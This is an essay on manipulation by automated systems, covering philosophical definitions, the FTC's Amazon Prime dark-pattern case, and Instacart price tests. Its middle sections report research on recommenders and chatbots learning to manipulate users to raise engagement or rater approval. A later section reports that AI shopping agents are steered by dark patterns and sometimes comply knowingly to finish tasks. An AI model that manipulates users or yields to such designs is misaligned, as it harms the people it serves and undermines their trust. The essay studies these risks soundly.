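# Protecting individuals against manipulation by automated systems

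## What manipulation and loss of agency mean

Software now selects much of what people encounter on a screen, such as the next post in a feed, the price on a product page, the timing of a notification or the reply from a chatbot. The companies that run this software mostly tune it to increase something they can measure, such as sales, viewing time or user ratings. Manipulation, in the broad sense, is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it instead of informing it. Loss of agency is a reduction in a person's ability to choose with adequate information, to act on their own settled aims, or to form their own beliefs and values. Philosophers have debated manipulation since at least the 1970s and still disagree about whether it has to be hidden, intended or harmful. This disagreement matters in practice because anyone writing a rule against manipulation has to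 specify which practices it covers.

### "Only two left"

A shopper is looking at a pair of boots online, and the site displays "only two left" under the price. If the warehouse really does hold two pairs, the message gives her a fact she can weigh when deciding whether to buy today. This is persuasion in the narrow sense, which means influence that offers someone reasons and leaves the choice with them. If the warehouse holds four hundred pairs, the shop is deceiving her, which means it is trying to make her believe something it knows to be false.

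The harder case is a message that is both true and carefully timed. The warehouse has held two pairs all day, so the message is accurate. But the shop's software uses the hour, scrolling speed and past purchases to predict when this shopper is tired, and it withholds the message until then because tired people check less and buy more. If something is wrong, it is the shop's reason for showing her the message at twenty to midnight when it could have shown it at noon.

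The example is invented but plausible. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) begins with journalists' finding that Facebook allowed advertisers to target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure".

Coercion, by contrast, removes every acceptable option but one, as the shop would if it froze the money in her account until she bought the boots. She would know exactly what was happening, and her reasoning would be sound when she gave in. A nudge, as the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word, rearranges a choice so that people predictably choose differently, while every option stays open at roughly the same price and effort. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging. The timed message resembles a nudge in that it closes off no option and changes no price, but the shop timed it to sell boots, whereas Thaler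 and Sunstein had in mind nudges that help people choose better by their own judgment.

### Hidden, corrupting or careless

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. By "covertly" they mean that the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily find out about it. The timed message fits this definition well, because the shopper can read it but cannot see the prediction that triggered it. The definition also distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both done openly.

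The view that manipulation must be hidden has trouble with cases where nothing is hidden from the target. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives two examples. In the first, a woman named Zaire works in online marketing and knows all about behavioural targeting. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, the adverts on her screen fill with baby products. She had no plans for children and knows exactly what the advertisers are doing and why, but she begins to doubt her decision anyway. In the second, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father repeatedly tells his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she travels to New York, until she cancels the trip out of guilt.

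Susser and colleagues would call an open influence of this kind coercion if the target cannot resist it, and persuasion by bad reasons if she can resist but gives in. This answer is consistent, but "coercion" seems too strong for the father, who has taken no option away from his daughter, and "persuasion" seems far too kind.

Klenk's further objection matters more for protection. If manipulation must stay hidden, a target who spots the trick has not been manipulated, so whether a salesman manipulated a customer depends on how alert the customer was. Policy could then drift towards teaching the public to be more watchful, which is politically easier than restraining manipulators. On the hidden-influence view, the boots case would no longer count as manipulation if the message carried a label reading "we show this message when you are likely to be tired", though the label would probably do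 little for the shopper at midnight.

In a second family of accounts, the fault lies in what manipulation does to the target's reasoning. Robert Noggle surveys these accounts in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). On the simplest version, manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. A strict reading excludes nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation, since guilt trips and peer pressure do not stop anyone from reasoning. A looser reading that counts any non-rational influence includes too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking or a candidate dressing up for a job interview.

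More promising versions hold that the manipulator corrupts reasoning without bypassing it. In a 1996 paper, Noggle proposed that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulators try to make them fall short. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. This account explains the timed message well. The message leaves the shopper's beliefs true but distorts her attention, so that she thinks about scarcity instead of whether she needs boots.

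But a teenager can nag for a new phone until a worn-out parent pays for it. The parent has no false beliefs or inappropriate emotions, and knows throughout that buying the phone is a mistake. Noggle answered in 2025 that this sort of pressure also works through a mistake, that of acting against one's own better judgement. He notes that another philosopher, Shlomo Cohen, doubts whether that holds generally.

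Klenk moves the fault out of the target's head altogether and into the influencer's priorities. On his account a person manipulates when two conditions hold:

- they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method;
- they disregard whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The manipulator's attitude is roughly "I would have used this method even if it had shown you no reasons." Klenk applies the test to notifications from a meditation app. The notifications pass if the designers chose them to show users that they have reason to meditate, but fail if the designers chose them to increase use of the app, whatever the reason for using it. The shop that timed its message also fails.

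Many other things also count as manipulation by this test. The shop manipulates its customer even with the true, untimed message if the owner put it there only because it sells. The well-dressed job candidate manipulates his interviewers, because he would wear the suit whether or not it gave them any useful information about him. Klenk accepts that very many economic exchanges are manipulative in his sense, but replies that such manipulation is not always wrong. Parents do it to small children, often rightly. His position is coherent, but it leaves open when careless influence becomes unacceptable, which is the question a regulator or designer most needs to settle.

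None of the three accounts is clearly better than the others, and some philosophers no longer expect one to be. Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features that a case may have to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests that it is often enough to name the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable. Recent EU laws forbid certain kinds of manipulation but, as Sax (2025) points out in *Manipulation*, never define the word. He does find some common elements among the definitions. Manipulators make other people serve the manipulator's ends, typically target weaknesses that they know or presume to be there, and try to hide what they are doing.

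### Engagement, A/B tests and recommender systems

Almost all of these accounts started from cases of one person manipulating another. Applying them to software requires some idea of what produces the software's behavior.

Engagement means measured activity, such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. It is a convenient target because the figures arrive within seconds, cost almost nothing to collect, cover every user, and have some connection to both advertising income and what people enjoy. The connection is loose, though. Someone may watch all twelve parts of a video series because it is good, or because after nine parts it feels wasteful to stop, and the log entry is the same in both cases. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example, and the point applies to engagement generally.

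An A/B test is an experiment that shows different versions of a screen, price or message to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. Suppose a shop randomly divides 100,000 visitors into two equal groups, and 3.0% of those who see page A buy something, compared with 3.3% of those who see page B. Random assignment should make the groups alike in every other respect, and a gap of that size in groups that large is unlikely to be luck. The shop can fairly conclude that page B caused the extra 150 sales, but it can't tell from the test how. Page B may have explained the product better, or it may have hidden the delivery charge. A company can run a few such tests a month by hand, or let software generate the variants and keep the winners without anyone looking at them.

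A recommender system predicts how a user will respond to each item and uses the predictions to choose and order what they see. For every candidate video or post, it estimates the chance of several responses (a click, a reply, a view to the end), multiplies each chance by a weight set by the company, and adds up the results. The items with the highest totals go to the top of the screen. The system then records what the user did, and engineers use the record to train the next version. The weights reflect the company's priorities. A feed that weights replies heavily will favour posts that start arguments if those posts get more replies.

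### How manipulation arises without a manipulator

Suppose the shop's software varies when "only two left" appears and keeps whatever timing sells the most boots. After a few weeks, it shows the line to certain customers late at night because late showings sold more. Nobody at the shop decided to exploit tiredness or wrote that into the code, but a thorough enough search for higher sales will find weaknesses that customers already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes more generally how an algorithm that tries out notifications and layouts, and keeps those that increase some behaviour, could settle on influences that anyone would call manipulation if a person had picked them deliberately.

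The danger grows when training rewards results over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues show this with a causal diagram adapted from work by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. At step *t*, a recommender receives data on the user's current state, *s*ₜ, shows a post, *a*ₜ, and collects a reward, *r*ₜ, which might be a click. If training counts only *r*ₜ, a post can score well only by getting a response from the user as she is now. If training counts the sum *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ and so on, a post can also score well by moving her into a next state, *s*ₜ₊₁, that produces more clicks. For example, a post that leaves her angrier or more predictable can increase her clicks on the posts she sees next week.

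Platforms including YouTube and Meta seemed in 2023 to be considering long-run targets of this kind. Carroll and colleagues note that one of the original motives was to get rid of clickbait, headlines that attract clicks but soon annoy the reader. Targets adopted to stop this short-term trick may therefore allow slower ones that are harder to detect. Even a company that trains its system only on immediate clicks may gradually shift toward long-run targets if its engineers keep adjusting the system and retain the changes that raise profit over the year.

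How far this has happened in real products is uncertain. Angry and sensational posts have spread, and companies have had to demote them by hand. The spread is what one would expect if recommenders had learned that anger increases engagement, but also if people simply like to write and share such posts. Carroll and colleagues count it as some evidence that systems can acquire manipulative behaviour, which seems about right. Outside researchers rarely get the access they would need to investigate further, and a company that proved its own system was manipulating users would mainly get bad publicity.

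Chatbots can come to manipulate people in other ways. Developers train language models on human writing, which includes many examples of manipulation, and then adjust them to win the approval of human raters, who may reward a confident tone over a correct answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that in experiments AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content.

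### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation by four elements and ask how to check for each one in an AI system.

An incentive exists when influencing people in some way would raise the reward that the system receives in training. Engineers can do more about incentives than about the other ingredients of manipulation. They can limit what the system can show, penalise it for changing users, or train it as though its outputs had no effect on the user's state. An incentive is not itself manipulation, because a system may have too little data, or too little influence over anyone, to act on it. A system might also do something manipulative by chance, without any incentive.

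Intent is meant to distinguish systematic effects from accidental ones. The researchers call a behaviour intended if the system can be understood as planning around its effect on some objective. They say this neither attributes a mind to software nor excuses the people who build it. One test, which they draw from work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, is whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. For example, if tired shoppers stopped buying boots and the system moved its message to the morning, the original timing was intended. This is difficult to establish for large models because nobody can directly observe what they predict or what objective they pursue.

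Some philosophers would drop the requirement of intent for machines, and others would say that machines only do something resembling manipulation. Another option, in the spirit of Klenk's account, is to hold designers responsible when they did not take enough care to keep manipulative methods out. Sax reaches a similar position from the legal side. Saying that someone was manipulated normally implies that the manipulator intended it and that it worked, but a court would seldom get proof of both in an individual case. He suggests looking instead at design choices that could reasonably be expected to manipulate at least some people.

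It is hard to say what must be hidden for an influence to count as covert. Users may not know that a system is operating, how it ranks things, or how its makers trained it, and hardly anyone knows all three. Asking people whether they noticed an influence works badly, because they may be wrong about the system and because being asked encourages them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues still think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, agreeing with Susser and disagreeing with Klenk. They would want more transparency whether or not it is.

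Harm sounds like the simplest of the four but may be the hardest to test for. A natural test is whether the person would have been better off without the system's action, which requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. Comparing people with their earlier selves doesn't work, because people change anyway, often for the better, for instance by reading the news. Some researchers therefore try to estimate "natural shifts", the changes that someone would have gone through with no recommender. But "no recommender" could mean a feed in order of date, a random feed, a competitor's app, or life without the platform, and each gives a different answer. Treating all influence as harmful doesn't avoid the problem, because some systems, such as a tutoring program that chooses the next mathematics exercise, exist to change what people believe.

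### Three questions about agency

Susser and colleagues worry about manipulation partly because it can cost people money, but they regard the threat to autonomy as the deeper harm. The philosopher Sarah Buss has disputed this connection, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices and that the manipulator usually counts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers the reply that false information and pressure can make people less able to reach the ends they have chosen, even though they still make choices. Manipulation can also increase a person's agency, as when a teacher manipulates a student into taking a course that later opens up careers to her. So it helps to ask about agency directly, using the three questions contained in the definition given at the start.

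Nobody reads everything, so an adequately informed choice has to mean roughly one made with knowledge of the facts that would have changed it. Researchers could stop a sample of buyers after the checkout and ask what they thought the total price was, whether the purchase would renew, and how many pairs were left. They could also show a randomly chosen group a page that states those facts plainly from the start. If far fewer people in that group buy, the original page's sales depended on buyers not knowing those facts.

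Judging whether a person could act on their settled aims requires a record of those aims from before the moment of temptation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a company such as Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommender take account of the answer. The gap between the hours users wanted and the hours they spent would be evidence, and so would the number who set themselves a limit and then overrode it. Neither would be conclusive, because people are entitled to change their minds, and someone who planned on ten hours and spent thirty may have found the extra time worthwhile. Asking users again afterwards helps to distinguish a change of mind from a failure to act on their aims. However, the companies best placed to ask have an incentive not to, because they stand to lose if users spend only the hours they wanted.

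The hardest of the three questions is whether the beliefs and values behind a choice are the person's own, because no one forms their values alone. The most useful evidence would come from experiments that randomly assign people to use a system or go without it, follow them for months, and measure how their opinions and wants diverge. A divergence would show that the system had changed the people who used it. To learn whether they regard the change as their own, researchers would have to explain to them how it came about and ask whether they still stand by it. Some would, but their approval is weaker evidence than it seems, since thoroughly successful manipulation would produce approval too.

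We can't answer any of these questions from a click, which records only that somebody did something at a certain moment. The record is the same whether a buyer was well informed, deceived or exhausted. A ticked consent box is not much better evidence, because the number of people who tick it depends on the layout of the screen. When the French data protection authority fined Google €150 million over cookie banners that made refusing harder than accepting, it cited studies in which fewer people consented once a "refuse all" button appeared on the first screen. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, so a company that cites consent to prove there was no manipulation is arguing in a circle.

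### Unavoidable influence and the charge of paternalism

A sceptic may say that this argument would make all influence count as manipulation, because every choice has to be presented in some way. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree when they hear the first. The shop has to show its message at some hour. The sceptic may then ask why any influence should be called manipulation if influence is unavoidable.

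The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies with a story about a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He cannot help bumping into other passengers, but he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out onto the platform just as the door closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable does not excuse this bump. Likewise, the shop cannot defend its midnight message by pointing out that every message appears at some time. The story does not establish which deliberate influences are wrong, however, and Noggle reports no consensus even on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Sceptics also have a fair point about how large the effects of manipulation are. In the 1990s the business ethicist Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence to argue that critics of advertising greatly overestimate its power, and an attempt to manipulate people is no proof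 that it worked.

The charge of paternalism is more serious. The critic Sarah Skwire objected that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, in their book about manipulative selling, inferred manipulation from purchases they thought foolish. She saw in this a contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Overruling people's choices on the ground that nobody could sincerely have made them would be a strange way to defend their autonomy.

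Rules for "vulnerable groups" run into the same difficulty. Vulnerability, a trait or circumstance that makes a person easier to influence against their interests, is often temporary. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Situating Vulnerability* that someone who is not vulnerable in January may become vulnerable by March, after a diagnosis or a divorce. They imagine a user who is seventy-eight, lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which category's rules should apply to her. Applying the strictest rules would penalise her for having several troubles at once. They argue that such labels also stigmatise people and license others to override what they say they need. They propose responding to the situation that shows up in a conversation and dropping the assessment when that situation ends. They would still consider group membership alongside other factors,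 and give it particular importance for children, whose risks may never show in what they type.

There are two replies to the general charge. First, protection can be judged by the person's own idea of a good life rather than the regulator's, which is the reason for asking people about their aims in advance. Second, a rule can restrict the seller's method without restricting the buyer's choice. If sellers were banned from timing messages to tiredness, anyone who wanted the boots could still buy them at any hour for the same price. These replies answer the charge in many cases, but not in the case of a person who is told exactly how an endless feed works and wants it anyway. The proposal from Xu and colleagues also raises a difficulty. A chatbot that recognises grief or exhaustion so that it can respond carefully has made the same inference that the shop made to sell boots, so the safeguard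 depends on what the company may do with that inference and how soon it must discard it.

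## Amazon Prime's sign-up and cancellation screens

A company can steer a shopper without knowing that she is grieving or tired. In one of the best-documented American cases, Amazon showed offers of Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and video streaming, to every non-member who tried to check out. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued in June 2023, alleging that millions of people had joined without meaning to. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) calls Amazon's designs dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer, deceive or obstruct users so that they make choices they would not otherwise make. Amazon settled in September 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. Much of what follows is therefore the FTC's account, although it quotes heavily from Amazon's own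 documents.

### Joining at the checkout

Prime cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year in 2023. Most new members started a free trial while buying something else, which became a paid subscription unless they cancelled. Lawyers call this a negative option, an offer in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to pay.

After filling her basket, an Amazon shopper confirmed her address and card by pressing a large orange "Continue" button at the lower right of each page. Before she could place the order, she had to go through what Amazon called the Universal Prime Decision Page. In May 2018 the orange button on that page, again towards the bottom right, read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it started a Prime trial, even if she then abandoned her basket. To refuse, she had to find a blue link on the left that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price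 was in small print at the foot of the page.

Another version enrolled people through the choice of delivery speed. Amazon preselected the fastest option, free same-day delivery "with a free trial of Amazon Prime", on a page that didn't state the price of Prime or warn that it would renew. The order total on the last page also left out Prime. On phones, a panel fixed to the lower part of the screen held the sign-up button and covered the terms. The small arrow that revealed them was right beside the button, so a shopper trying to check the price could tap the button by mistake and join Prime.

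### Leaving through "Iliad"

From 2016 until about April 2023, Prime members in the United States who wanted to cancel online had to go through a process that Amazon staff called Iliad, the name of Homer's epic about the Trojan War. According to the FTC, the process worked as follows on a computer.

| Page | What the member saw | How to get closer to cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prime account page | Membership details, reached through the eleventh link in the third column of a menu | Open "Manage Membership", then press "End Membership", which only opened the next page |
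| 2. "Journey with Prime" | A summary of the services she had used, with links to deals, videos and music | Press "Continue to Cancel", which sat between "Remind Me Later" and "Keep My Benefits" |
| 3. Other ways to pay | Annual billing, discounts for students and people on government assistance, and a warning about lost benefits | Press "Continue to Cancel" again |
| 4. Final choices | Five buttons: remind me, keep, pause, end on the renewal date, end now | Press "End Now", the last of the five |

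Cancelling took at least six clicks on a computer and eight on a phone, while joining took one or two. Most of the other links in the cancellation process led members out of it with their subscriptions intact. The FTC counts only "End Now" as cancelling immediately. That is accurate but a little harsh, since the button above it stopped the subscription from renewing, which many people would call cancelling. Even so, members who had already pressed "End Membership" had to confirm their decision three more times.

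Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports that cancellations fell by 14% after Iliad was introduced, according to documents leaked to the news site Insider. That figure alone doesn't show how many members gave up on cancelling and how many stayed because they were reminded of a benefit or found a cheaper plan. Two other pieces of evidence suggest that a fair number gave up. An internal working group reported that some customers left Iliad early because they mistakenly believed they had finished cancelling. Amazon also knew what share of the members who entered Iliad in 2020 without cancelling then used no Prime service for thirty days. Members who had decided to stay for the free delivery would probably have ordered something in that time. The percentage is redacted in the public complaint, as are most of the figures that would show the scale of the problem.

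### The "clarity" tests

By 2018 Amazon's researchers had found that the sign-up button at the checkout did not make clear that it signed people up for Prime, that shoppers missed the link for declining, and that they did not notice the price. A team on a project called Lucent tested a clearer version on a small group of American shoppers, and sign-ups fell. In that version, the button said "Start your 30-day FREE trial", the link said "No Thanks", and the price appeared outside the fine print.

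In September 2018 executives met to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was "willing to lose" to prevent unintended ones. The Prime managers opposed any change that would lower subscriber numbers, since Amazon judged their performance largely by those numbers. The design researchers wanted the changes, and Amazon judged them partly by how many customer frustrations they eliminated. The Prime side won and ended the project.

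Every year, executives weighed clearer pages against Prime's business results. In June 2019 Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice-president, told the Prime team to improve the pages, but only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020 Amazon introduced a proper "No thanks" button, a visible price and clearer wording. By November these changes looked likely to make Prime miss its financial goals, and in December executives reversed them. In 2021 two executives rejected clearer sign-up pages, approving a memo that cited "the shock to business performance". The FTC formally demanded information in March 2021, and it attributes the changes Amazon made afterwards to pressure from regulators in the United States and Europe.

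Pages like these can appear without anyone intending to deceive, as with the shop's midnight message. Suppose 100,000 shoppers see a plain page and 10,000 join, 300 of them by mistake. Another 100,000 see a page whose button mentions only free shipping, and 10,900 join, 1,500 of them by mistake. An A/B test that counts sign-ups shows a gain of 900 for the second page, even though 300 fewer people joined on purpose. The designers keep that page and test the next change against it. If ten rounds of testing each raise sign-ups by 3%, the total rises by 34%, and undoing all ten changes would then show up as a 26% drop. Prime staff described something similar in 2020, when they wrote that Amazon had "accumulated a significant clarity debt" by judging experiments on sign-ups and paid memberships, with the existing pages as the baseline.

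This explains how such pages could arise, but it does not excuse keeping them. By 2018 managers knew that some people had signed up by mistake, yet they kept choosing pages by a measure that counted those sign-ups as successes. Klenk would call that manipulation even if nobody wanted to deceive, because the managers disregarded whether the button gave people a reason to join. Neil Lindsay, then the executive in charge of Prime, allegedly told designers that the company was "okay" with the situation because people who joined unknowingly would discover what a great programme it was. Some surely did, but Amazon could still have deducted unknowing members from its test results, since it surveyed people who cancelled and in 2020 estimated how many members did not know they had subscribed.

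### Two laws and one ruling

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and each adjective has its own test. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. A button that offers free shipping and starts a subscription fits the test for deception fairly well. Against a charge of unfairness, a company in Amazon's position can argue that consumers could have avoided the injury, because the price was on the decision page and the link for declining worked.

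The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 is narrower and easier to apply. A company selling a negative option online has three duties:

- to disclose all material terms clearly and conspicuously before it obtains the customer's billing information;
- to obtain her express informed consent before charging her;
- to provide a simple way to stop the charges.

The Act also allows civil penalties for a first violation, which Section 5 alone generally does not.

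Amazon lost on the first duty before the trial began. It argued that it obtained consent to use a customer's card for Prime at the same moment as it disclosed the terms. Courthouse News reported that Judge John Chun ruled on 17 September 2025 that "no reasonable jury" could accept this, because the checkout collected billing details before disclosing the terms. That finding concerned the order of the pages and did not settle whether they had tricked anyone. Chun also held that the Act covered Prime, and that Lindsay and another executive had authority over the sign-up and cancellation screens. He rejected Amazon's claim that the law was too vague to enforce, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). He left the jury to decide whether cancelling had been "simple". The trial opened on 22 September, and the parties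 settled three days later.

Amazon had called the FTC's claims "false on the facts". When it settled, it said it had always followed the law and worked hard to make joining and leaving clear. It also said the settlement largely required the sign-up and cancellation process it had used for several years, as California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* reports. This last claim is partly right. By late 2022 Amazon's decision page displayed the price more prominently and offered a plain "No thanks", and in 2023 Amazon shortened the Iliad cancellation process. However, the amended complaint shows that in September 2023 some shoppers still saw an orange button stacked on a grey box reading "Enjoy Prime FREE for 30 days", a design that the settlement prohibits.

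### The settlement and the refunds

Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion is a civil penalty and $1.5 billion is for refunds. Every sign-up page must show the price, state that the subscription renews, and refer to Prime on its sign-up button. It must also offer a clear way to decline that does not mention giving up free shipping. Amazon must disclose the subscription's terms before it takes payment details. Members must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join, by a process that is not "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming".

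The order sets no maximum number of clicks, and Amazon may still make offers to departing members and test new designs. But Amazon must keep a copy of every distinct sign-up and cancellation screen it uses over the next five years, so the FTC can at least see what the tests produce. The restrictions last ten years and cover only Prime, although the FTC had alleged similar designs at Audible, Kindle Unlimited and other Amazon subscriptions.

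TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* reports that the penalty was the largest ever for breaking an FTC rule and that the FTC estimated 35 million people had been affected. According to the complaint, Prime's subscription fees total $25 billion a year, so the $2.5 billion settlement equals about five weeks of fees. The order to change the screens may deter other companies more than the payment does.

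The order bases refunds on a rough test of who had wanted Prime. It grants automatic refunds of membership fees, up to $51, to people who joined through one of the disputed screens between June 2019 and June 2025 and used no more than three Prime benefits in any twelve-month period. People who used up to ten could submit a claim. The test is bound to deny refunds to some people who joined by accident but then received fast delivery on a dozen ordinary purchases, and to give refunds to some who joined deliberately and forgot about it.

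The $51 cap covered little more than three months of fees. A revised order in September 2026 raised it to $200, enough for a full year, and extended eligibility to people who had used up to twenty benefits. AARP's *Millions of Customers Will Soon Receive up to $200* explains that these payments were to start on 1 October, with no claim required. If the total falls short of a set threshold by February 2027, Amazon must send another $149 to people who received $51 in the first round. KIRO 7's *Amazon Prime customers could receive up to $200 in refunds* (2026) reported that refunds had passed $845 million, or 56% of the fund, by 19 September 2026, almost a year after the settlement.

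### The lost "click to cancel" rule

The Prime case took four and a half years from the first formal demand to the settlement, which bound only one company. Meanwhile, in October 2024, the FTC adopted a general "click to cancel" rule that would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. The judges held that the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which the law requires for any rule likely to affect the economy by more than $100 million a year.

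The 2010 Act still applies, but the FTC must argue case by case what "simple" means. In December 2025 it invited comments on a petition to restart the rulemaking. Any amended FTC subscription rule will supersede the order's requirements for Prime's screens, so a weaker rule could loosen Amazon's obligations.

### How much a screen can change

Amazon's own figures are blacked out, so the best public evidence on the size of these effects comes from experiments. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz asked nearly 2,000 American adults about privacy and then offered them an identity-theft protection plan that was free at first and then billed monthly. They randomly assigned each person to one of three designs.

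People in the neutral group could accept or decline. Those in the mild group could choose "accept", which was marked as recommended, or "other options". Anyone who chose "other options" then had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. In the aggressive group, people who kept declining also had to sit through several timed screens about identity theft and then answer a confusingly worded question about whether they wanted to refuse.

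| Design | Accepted | Sign-ups per 100,000 visitors | Extra sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.3% | 11,300 | – |
| Mild | 25.8% | 25,800 | 14,500 |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 41,900 | 30,600 |

Tripling the monthly price from $2.99 to $8.99 made no significant difference. The aggressive design annoyed people, and more of them abandoned the survey, but the mild one caused no comparable backlash. The mild design is therefore more worrying, since a company could gain those 14,500 sign-ups without customers noticing much to complain about. People with less education were also more susceptible to the mild design.

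In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques one at a time. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, and the FTC accused Amazon of using versions of hidden information and obstruction. Messages urging people to act now did not increase purchases, which is weak evidence against the effectiveness of messages like "only two left".

The experiments cannot show how many Prime members joined by mistake. The participants were answering a survey and were never charged, so the researchers could not see who would have noticed the first bill, cancelled, or been glad of the service. Unlike the experiments, a real shop also has a reputation to protect and sees the same customers again. The extra acceptances were not necessarily all mistakes, since some people may have wanted the plan once they had thought about identity theft.

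### When software does the shopping

More people now let AI agents, programs that operate a web browser on a user's behalf, do their shopping and manage their accounts. Tests so far suggest that agents may not be a reliable defence against a page like Amazon's, even though they don't get tired and can read the small print every time. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on imitation shops, streaming services and news sites where individual dark patterns could be switched on and off. A single dark pattern succeeded 41% of the time on average.

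In *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), a set of 700 browsing tasks, dark patterns steered AI agents to the outcome the designer wanted in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and those given more time to reason were more susceptible, and neither written warnings nor a second model acting as a guard reliably helped. *SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which inserted dark patterns into real websites, found that people and agents responded more similarly. Both did badly with preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, but resisted cruder designs.

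Much of the difference between these results probably comes from the choice of tasks and designs, so none of the percentages should be read as a general rate. The agents also ran on models from 2025, which newer ones have overtaken. But more capable models were easier to steer in one of the tests, so we can't assume that better models alone will solve the problem. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason. The agents in that study sometimes noticed a manipulative design but went along with it because they put finishing the task first. Having a person supervise the agent helped, but it took up some of the attention that the agent was supposed to save.

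Under the Amazon order, a disclosure must be easy for "reasonable consumers" to notice and understand, and consumers must give their own express consent. The order does not specify how these requirements apply when a software agent presses the orange button and its owner never sees the page.

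## Instacart's price tests and the bans on personalised pricing

Shoppers on Instacart, a grocery delivery app, could see the price of a carton of eggs but not what other people were paying for the same carton. It took several hundred volunteers to find out. Their results contributed to a US debate about personalised pricing, which means using data about a particular customer to set that customer's price. In many US laws, it is called surveillance pricing.

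### Five prices for a dozen eggs

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes the experiment, which the think tank ran in September 2025 with the consumer group Consumer Reports and the non-profit newsroom More Perfect Union. Most of the 437 volunteers joined a video call, chose the same Safeway or Target store in Instacart, and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time. They sent in screenshots and stopped before paying. A smaller group did this in a conference room in Washington, D.C., to rule out location as a cause of price differences.

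After discarding incomplete submissions, the researchers had 193 to analyse. They found more than one price for 74% of the items. On those items, the gap between the lowest and highest price averaged 13%, and the widest gap was 23%. At one Washington Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Basket totals varied less, by about 7% on average, partly because high and low prices offset each other. One shopper with the cheapest basket in her test still had the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

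The researchers estimate that swings of this size could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of what Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. That is too high as a forecast, because a family would lose $1,200 only if it got the highest price for its basket every week and would otherwise have got the lowest. It is also unclear whether the tests raised prices overall, because the study has no record of what the store would have charged without them. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the top price for a box of crackers, $4.89, and the rest saw one of three lower prices. If $4.89 was the normal price, nobody paid extra for those crackers because of the test.

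A smaller finding is more directly relevant to manipulation. Every shopper at one Washington store saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it was $5.29 for some people and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. Nobody paid more as a result, but the discount looked bigger to some shoppers than to others. The four figures can't all have been the store's earlier price, unless shoppers were also seeing different prices before the discount.

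### What Instacart admitted and what it stopped

Instacart replied that the tests were short, involved only ten retail partners, assigned customers at random and used no personal or demographic data. The researchers' analysis supports this account but does not prove it. They compared shoppers by age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart, and found only small differences that were not statistically meaningful. However, with 193 people spread over five tests, they could easily have missed a modest effect, and they had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests.

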